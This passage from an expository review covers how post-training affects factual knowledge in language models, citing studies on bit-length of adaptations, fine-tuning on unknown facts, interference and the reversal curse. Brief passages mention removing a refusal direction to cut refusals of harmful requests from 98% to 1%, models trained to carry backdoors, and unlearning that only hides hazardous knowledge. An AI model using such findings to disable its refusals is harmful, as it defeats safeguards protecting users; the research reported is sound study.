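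With no adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

Most of those bits are probably not about the task. In a program that stores a prompt, the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If these two programs were of that type, as their lengths suggest, only 654 and 288 bits were left for the prompts.

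The translation result comes closest to testing whether the model already knew facts. A translator needs thousands of arbitrary word pairs, because no rule can be used to work out that the French for "dog" is "chien". At 10 bits each, 288 bits would hold fewer than 30 pairs that were new to the model. Nearly all of Olmo3-7B's French must therefore have been in its weights already, and the model needed only a little information about how to use it.

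### What post-training changes in the count

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits improved the score very little. The pattern was similar on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as avoiding commas. The pretrained model needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score on that test.

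They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with little further information. This states the behavioural claim more exactly but also shows a weakness in it. A prompt of a few hundred bits brings out much of what a base model can do, but the rest took thousands of times more information, and in ordinary use post-training supplies that information.

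The comparison is uncertain because all the lengths are upper bounds. The pretrained model might reach its best score with far fewer than 5 million bits, in which case post-training saves fewer bits than it appears to. The researchers tried to find shorter programs by combining stored examples with stored weights, but failed.

The post-training data for both families also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so a post-trained model that needs no further help with GSM8K may already have been trained for it. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they tested translation and logical inference as further checks. If the pretrained versions here also predate midtraining, some of the savings come from midtraining.

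SmolLM3 fits the summary less well. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, which took a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of the model itself (3 billion weights at 16 bits each), so the program was in effect a replacement model. Post-training then raised the best score to 82.8%, so for this model it did more than reduce the number of bits needed to reach an existing score, at least judging by the programs found so far.

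The measure does provide a good answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. Because the target score is part of the definition, reaching 70% on a task can take few bits while the last few points take far more. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 1.2 million bits, and even the largest programs did not improve on that substantially. Scores can therefore keep rising with more examples even if a good score takes little information. But this reply makes the hypothesis more modest, so it no longer implies that a little training brings out everything an assistant can do.

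### Superficial changes outside the output layer

The other critique that Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer is Chen and colleagues' *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. Chen and colleagues retrained only a base model's output layer to match the assistant's next-token probabilities, and counted whatever this recovered as superficial. They also fine-tuned the same base models on LIMA's examples. The table gives percentages for Llama-2, and its TruthfulQA columns count answers that were both true and informative.

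| Version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| With LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| With a new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Assistant | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the assistant's gain in maths and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the gain in safety. Training on LIMA's 1,000 good examples closed only about a quarter of the TruthfulQA gap for the smaller model and a little over half for the larger one. The output layer had an advantage, though, because it was trained on questions from the same tests, including 717 of TruthfulQA's 817.

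Chen and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a problem about pastries. With the new output layer, the base model set the problem out step by step, as the assistant did, and correctly calculated three costs of $204, $160 and $330. But it added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training improves reasoning as well as style.

When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores, while other types of program were both shorter and more accurate. So when the method fails to match an assistant, that is poor evidence that the missing part was new knowledge, since a change elsewhere in the network may do better with less information.

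Laubrock (2026) gives direct evidence in *Represented but misread* that such changes happen elsewhere. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether statements, with and without negation, were true or false. In every model, probes could read almost perfectly from the activations whether a statement was true. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

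Laubrock then traced the repair to weights in the middle layers by combining the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, and by copying activations between the two versions. Retraining only the output layer would have missed much of this change, even though the base model already contained the information. In one of the four models Laubrock traced, post-training also substantially changed how the network represented the statement itself, so the repair was not always just a better use of existing information.

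Post-training can also make a model's answers worse. When the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote German texts, probes again separated the two groups well, but post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to the difference on average. Both tasks require judging text in the prompt, which is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling one.

### How many facts fit in a small update

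Since Olmo3-32B's 1.2-million-bit program is only about the size of one ordinary picture file, it may seem too small to teach a model much. But facts are small too. Picking one answer from 1,000 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so the program has room for up to

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000}{10} = 120{,}000$$

such choices. A fact also needs a subject. Naming one person out of a million takes about 20 more bits, which brings the total to 30 bits per fact and the limit down to 40,000 facts. The table applies the same arithmetic to updates of other sizes.

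| Size of update in bits | Choices among 1,000 answers | Facts, with subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 20 | 6 |
| 4,358 | 435 | 145 |
| 1.2 million | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 166,000 |

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the smallest update, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which a fixed formula spreads across the network's weights. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. An update of that size can hold at most half a dozen facts, so it can't have taught the model much about the world.

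That experiment began with an assistant, however, so it shows how little it takes to improve an assistant, not to make one. The starting score on GSM8K is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the model before this training, which would make the gain less than four points. The average over six maths tests still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

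Supervised fine-tuning did worse with so few numbers, reaching only 83% on GSM8K, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information each method supplies. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a demonstration carries information, and nothing marks which tokens matter for the task. The model therefore learns wording and incidental details along with the method, and could learn facts in the same way.

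The smallest datasets in the table are too small to supply many new facts. Size alone doesn't rule this out for datasets of about a million bits or more, including LIMA. If LLaMA could compress LIMA's 750,000 training tokens to 2 bits each, an invented but plausible figure, they would come to 1.5 million bits. Most of those bits would encode wording, and models are slow to learn new facts from fine-tuning, so the model would gain far fewer facts than 1.5 million bits could hold. Establishing this requires comparing what the examples contain with what the assistant can state, because the dataset's small size isn't enough to show it.

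Zhou and colleagues did part of such a check. Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as advice or a letter, and LIMA did about as well on the prompts without one. They compared only formats. Checking facts would mean searching the training responses for the facts in LIMA's answers. The same kind of search would help explain why LLaMA 13B gained seven points on Natural Questions after training on 6,000 trivia questions from ChatGPT. If few of the tested answers appear among the 6,000, the gain came from practice at answering questions.

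## What post-training does to facts in the weights

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the premise that post-training adds no new facts. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on facts it lacked, and measured both how well it learned them and what happened to the facts it already had.

### Sorting facts by how often the base model gives them

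The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. Each asks for one fact about one subject, such as where Paris is located. For every question, the researchers made ten few-shot prompts with four randomly chosen examples each. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when always choosing the most probable token, and 16 more sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

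| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
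| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

WeaklyKnown probably includes some lucky guesses. The weights could in principle also contain Unknown facts that no prompt elicited. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other questions, it still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. If the weights did contain those facts, training the model to answer questions did not bring them out.

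### Slow to learn, and costly once learned

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They tested each copy on questions that were not in its training data, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They measured accuracy first at early stopping, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. They measured it again at convergence, after 50 passes, when the model answered every training question correctly.

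The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). At early stopping it had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to its test accuracy. At convergence they did real damage, and the damage grew with their share of the data. A simple formula fits the results well:

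$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. In a dataset that is half Unknown, $U$ can reach 0.5, so learning all the Unknown facts should cost about 4.2 points. The measured fall for such a dataset was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The model also got worse at types of questions that were absent from the training data, though Unknown examples had a smaller effect there (a coefficient of −3.0). For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

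The clearest results come from datasets drawn from a single category. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
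| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

With early stopping, a model trained only on facts it lacked still scored 37.5%, about six points below the best result. Those examples can hardly have helped by supplying facts, so they must have taught the model how to answer, as the behavioural claim predicts. By convergence, its score had fallen to 25.8%, and it got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered all of them correctly with every prompt.

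The MaybeKnown row is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Training on MaybeKnown facts raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Both datasets teach the same answer format, so the difference must come from how well the model retrieves facts it knows less reliably. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining but learn more than style from fine-tuning. They tested only one model, and only on short-answer questions.

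### Does fine-tuning teach a model to guess?

Leo Gao in 2021, and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023, had already suggested why new facts might do harm. They argued that training a model to state facts it lacks teaches it to make things up. Suppose a contractor writes a training example saying that a minor chemist was born on 4 March. Training on it reinforces reporting what the model knows if it already has the date, but otherwise reinforces giving a precise date without any basis, which the model may then do for other chemists. The contractor usually can't tell which behavior the example will reinforce.

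One of Gekhman and colleagues' experiments fits this theory. They took the dataset that was half Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. With the new labels, longer training also stopped lowering accuracy on the attempted questions. The model's "I don't know" answers evidently reflected, to some extent, which facts it lacked. But relabeling also removed the new facts from the training data, so the experiment can't separate the harm of learning to guess from that of storing new facts.

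The guessing theory also doesn't easily explain the results on the HighlyKnown questions. A model that has learned to guess when it lacks an answer should still give the answers it has. The theory could explain the fall to 55.8% only if the model had learned to guess even when it knows the answer.

### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause. They first reproduced the effect in open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts rose to 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown ones. Accuracy stayed level when they left out the Unknown facts.

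They compared three explanations: that the model learns to guess, that it runs out of room to store facts, and that new facts corrupt old ones about similar things. To test these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about places with codes lowered it by at most 4.

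If the model had been running out of capacity, the damage should have been about equal in both cases. The same is true if it had been learning a general habit of guessing, because it had no prior knowledge of either kind of place. Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate kinds of names by replacing parts of the spliced names with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's activations for each kind of name were to its activations for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction.

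| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Spliced name, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced name, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a matrix. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The store is the sum, over all known facts, of the answer's vector times the subject's key:

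$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the model picks the $y$ with the highest score $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, it is zero and the old fact is safe. The key for Bergadena overlaps a good deal with the key for Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. Enough such pushes, and Greece overtakes Italy. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account, which predicts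 which facts will suffer more and not by how much.

I would not say, on this evidence, that guessing plays no part.

A model could learn to invent countries for codes but not for ordinary-looking names, and a habit that spreads more strongly to more similar questions would produce the same graded pattern. The experiment does exclude a habit that affects all questions equally.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar effect when questions were worded alike. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for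 people it had already been taught about. In reasoning tasks, the drop was 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Shared tokens may largely explain both this result and that of Kaplan and colleagues, who call the overlap in their experiment semantic but used spliced names that also share tokens with real ones.

Dang and colleagues traced the errors partly to attention, which lets a network draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name just before answering. They then trained a model on unknown facts, followed by a batch of known facts that made up the last 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in at random worked less well. The people in the test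 appeared in neither batch, so the model must have kept the facts about them throughout, and the unknown facts had damaged its ability to recall them.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the damage, developers should be able to reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues' first remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They train the model for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy, and continue training on all the facts with the loss

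$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}},$$

where the second term penalizes the model for giving next-token probabilities that differ from the frozen copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves did little good.

The second remedy is to train only part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

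| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned to answer questions but learned almost none of the new facts. This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning can happen separately, at least for short factual questions.

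Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. They used a larger model to grade the answers and separately tested facts that the base model had gotten right.

| Training | Answers the judge preferred | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
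| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Attention-only training produced about 70% of the preference gain from standard fine-tuning. If attention-only training keeps the model from learning new facts here, as it did in the controlled experiment, most of the model's improvement as an assistant did not depend on new facts. Standard fine-tuning also reduced accuracy only modestly, to 2.5 points below the base model, though accuracy had been higher partway through training.

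### Adding facts on purpose

Developers can deliberately add many facts through later training, usually by continued pretraining, which trains a finished model to predict new text. EntiGraph, a method described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), generates that text by having a language model write about the connections between people, places and things in a small set of documents. After training on 455 million tokens of this text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of four-option questions about the documents without access to them during the test, up from 39.5%. Each doubling of the amount of text added about the same number of percentage points. Training on rephrased versions of the documents worked much less well.

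In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways of studying each document, such as building a timeline or quizzing itself, and then use them to write training text. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each of several methods. SimpleWikiQA has obscure questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and the FinanceBench questions used here ask for information from company filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

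| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the best result matched the base model's score with the relevant documents in its prompt (65.9%). It is unclear how many of these facts were new to the model. The researchers point out that every mainstream model has been pretrained on Wikipedia several times over, so some of the gain may come from making weakly stored facts easier to recall. The company filings are a better test of new facts if they appeared less often in the base model's pretraining data.

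Pretraining settings worked at a larger scale. When the researchers added more Wikipedia articles at a learning rate typical of fine-tuning, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more general text restored accuracy. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, and it beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

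Further training can also add facts to a finished assistant. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 265 documents, mostly fiction, of about 6,000 tokens each, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 700 million tokens of rewritten documents and generated questions. This training text was more than 400 times as long as the originals. The assistant then answered 67.0% of questions about the documents from memory, compared with about 65% when relevant passages were looked up and put in the prompt. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 100 times the original text to match looking passages up, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 800 times.

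In their experiments, adding questions about unrelated medical records to training on the rewritten stories improved the model's answers about the stories. The medical questions contained nothing about the stories, so they must have helped the model recall or use what it had learned from the other text. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, presumably because they also supplied facts.

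The no-new-facts premise therefore holds in common practice but is not a law. Methods that reliably add facts use hundreds or thousands of times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples, and they state each fact in many ways. Developers also have a reason to keep new facts out of fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers chose instruction examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining.

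### Comparing the two models' internals

If post-training mostly leaves facts alone, a base model and its assistant should process the same fact in much the same way. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They located facts by a method called causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its activations at every layer and token.
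2. Give it a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again with one activation replaced by the matching one from the true statement, and measure how far the model's verdict moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

Repeating the third step for every layer and token produces a map of where the fact affects the verdict. For the Llama models, the base model's maps correlated with those of its post-trained versions at 0.979 to 0.998. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, which removes noise but also makes the maps agree wherever neither shows a strong effect. The maps also show only where in the network a fact matters, and two models could use the same layers while holding different facts.

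Copying activations from one model into the other reveals more. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the assistant, but those from the assistant often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the assistant can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones. It is unclear whether the new representations hold new facts or old facts in a new form. Most of the test statements were simple ones about cities, numbers and translations, which are unlikely to be facts that only the assistant has learned. Another set, taken from data used to fine-tune some of the models, gave the same results, but the base model may already have learned those facts too.

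They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to find a direction that separates the two. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the Llama assistant's activations about as accurately as the assistant's own probe did, within four points on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also flipped the assistant's verdicts about as effectively as adding the assistant's own direction.

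The results for refusal were different. Removing the Llama assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Adding the assistant's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The change was smaller in a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the researchers added the base model's direction. Post-training evidently changed how the model handles refusal much more than how it handles truth, as the behavioural claim implies.

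Du and colleagues could not explain why assistants are more confident than base models. They examined last-layer neurons that make a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order, and found largely the same neurons, with similar properties, in both kinds.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written as part of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a finer comparison, between each neuron in a fine-tuned model and the same neuron in the base version. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has one fixed output vector, and when active it adds a multiple of that vector to the network's internal state. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Their models had been specially trained to produce particular faults, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger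 sets off. Because these behaviours are narrow, the finding may not extend to the broad training that makes an assistant, and it does not directly concern facts.

Fine-tuning could also teach a model new facts while reusing its existing neurons. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented related concepts. If models build facts from shared parts like these, fine-tuning could add a fact by combining existing neurons in a new way.

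Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that stops giving an answer after further training may therefore still have the fact in its weights, as Dang and colleagues' model did.

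## Facts stored in a form that questions cannot reach

Fine-tuning can stop a model from giving a fact that is still in its weights. Pretraining can make a fact inaccessible from the start. A model may memorise a sentence perfectly but be unable to answer a question about it, even after extensive training on questions of the same kind.

### One hundred thousand invented lives

Showing this requires full control of the pretraining text, because web text may already contain any question used to test the model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and works in the city where the employer has its headquarters. A biography gives each of these six attributes one sentence, chosen from about 50 templates.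 In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the six sentences always come in the same order.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Pretrain a model on all the biographies until it reproduces them almost perfectly.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half.

After full fine-tuning, the model correctly answered nearly every question about the first half. On the second half, its best average accuracy was 9.7%, and even that overstates how much it could recall. The model got 33% of birth dates right, and always answering "New York" gets 13.7% of work cities right. Those two attributes would account for about eight of the 9.7 points.

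A model five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way, and so did models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

Changing the pretraining text did help. The table gives average accuracy on the second half of the people after the same kind of fine-tuning.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers (%) |
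|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five shuffled copies with the same wording | 70 |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41 |
| Five wordings, with sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

These versions add no facts about anyone. Shuffling the sentences of a single biography made results slightly worse, so the benefit comes from seeing the same person described in several different ways rather than from shuffling.

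Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for later. With only one biography per person, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%. Questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining data. The model first learned facts from the questions and later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test. If the effect holds at realistic proportions, the question-and-answer text that developers now put into midtraining may change how a base model stores facts, as well as how it responds to questions.

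### What the employer is tied to

Anya's biography shows what probably goes wrong. In it, she was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied at MIT, focused on Communications, "had a professional role at Meta Platforms" and worked in Menlo Park.

Suppose this is her only biography. Her name, birth date, birth city, university and major all appear before "Meta Platforms", so the model can use any of them to predict it. It doesn't need the name, because the birth date and city alone identify almost everyone. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. A model that has learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from "born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton" will complete the biography correctly. But a question about which company Anya Briar Forger worked for gives only her name.

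The birth date is the exception because it is the first attribute after the name. That fits the model's much better score on birth dates, although 33% is still poor.

Suppose the training data instead has five biographies of Anya, with the facts worded and ordered differently in each. One mentions Meta after Princeton, another after Communications, and another may mention it first. Only her name comes before "Meta Platforms" every time, so the model can most easily learn to link her name to her employer, which is the link it needs to answer a question about where she works.

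Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the final layer at different points in a biography. When the model was pretrained on one biography per person, the employer probe was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to over 99%. With five shuffled wordings per person, it was almost 100% accurate before the biography had mentioned any attribute. The accuracy of a second probe, which was given only the person's name, closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions.

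A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent at that point, since a more complicated readout might find it. But fine-tuning, which could have changed the readout, also failed on the same facts.

The model also seems to learn a general way of storing facts. The chance that Anya's employer never comes first in five shuffled biographies is $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%. Many people's employers therefore never appear directly after their names, yet the model could name nearly everyone's employer. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five biographies each to the pretraining data and fine-tuned only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia instead of the celebrities did not have this effect.

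In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied the problem with a tiny model, 100 facts and ten artificial kinds of context. When each fact appeared in very few contexts, the model in some set-ups never learned to recall it in new ones, however long it trained. But when the researchers copied in the input and output layers of a model trained on varied data, the remaining layers could learn to recall facts in new contexts from the same unvaried data. The network could therefore store the facts in a usable form, but training on unvaried text alone didn't teach it to do so.

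### Facts that come out only in order

In a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested models that could recall facts well on slightly different questions. A model that correctly gave Anya's full birth date could fail when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the month and day first, and the model apparently had to write them before it could produce "1996".

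The model could name nearly everyone's birth month, but it also had difficulty with whether a person was born in an even month. After 10,000 training examples, it answered this question correctly only 75.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 94.2% when the model also trained on examples that named the month first and then named the month itself before answering.

This failure fits the behavioural claim much better. Post-training can teach a model the habit of writing down the month before judging it, so an assistant that works in steps could beat its base model here without having learned any new facts.

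### The reversal curse

Writing more doesn't generally help when the question reverses the order of the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. Each description fits only one person, so the reversed statement follows logically.

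The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probability it gave a random name from the training data, and found no detectable difference at any model size. If the model had known the reversed fact and merely failed to write it, the right name should have been at least slightly more probable. They also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help. Yet models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so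 they have the necessary logic.

The same team asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name the child of each of those parents, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had already named the parent in every one of these pairs, so the 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%.

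The Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. GPT-4's post-training might have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but the Llama-1 base models had no such training.

Berglund and colleagues tested invented facts only through fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li, in their companion paper, pretrained a model from scratch, gave it all six of a person's attributes, and asked for just the first name. Accuracy stayed near zero, even when pretraining included five shuffled wordings and reverse questions about other people. It improved only when some attributes came before the name in the pretraining text. Varied wording helps a model answer more questions about a fact, but only questions that start from something that comes before the answer in the text.

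### Is the reversed fact there at all?

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training signal is the cause. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director", training adjusts the weights to predict "the director" from the name, but doesn't reward changes that would help predict the name from "the director".

The matrix model of memory that Kaplan and colleagues used to explain interference makes this concrete. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob. With $k$ for a subject's key and $u$ for an answer's vector, it stores

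$$W = u_{\text{Bob}}\, k_{\text{Alice}}^\top.$$

Asking about Alice gives Bob a high score. If we ask about Bob instead, the score for Alice is

$$u_{\text{Alice}}^\top W k_{\text{Bob}} = (u_{\text{Alice}}^\top u_{\text{Bob}})(k_{\text{Alice}}^\top k_{\text{Bob}}),$$

which is zero if the two people's vectors are at right angles. Every other name scores zero too, so the model can only guess.

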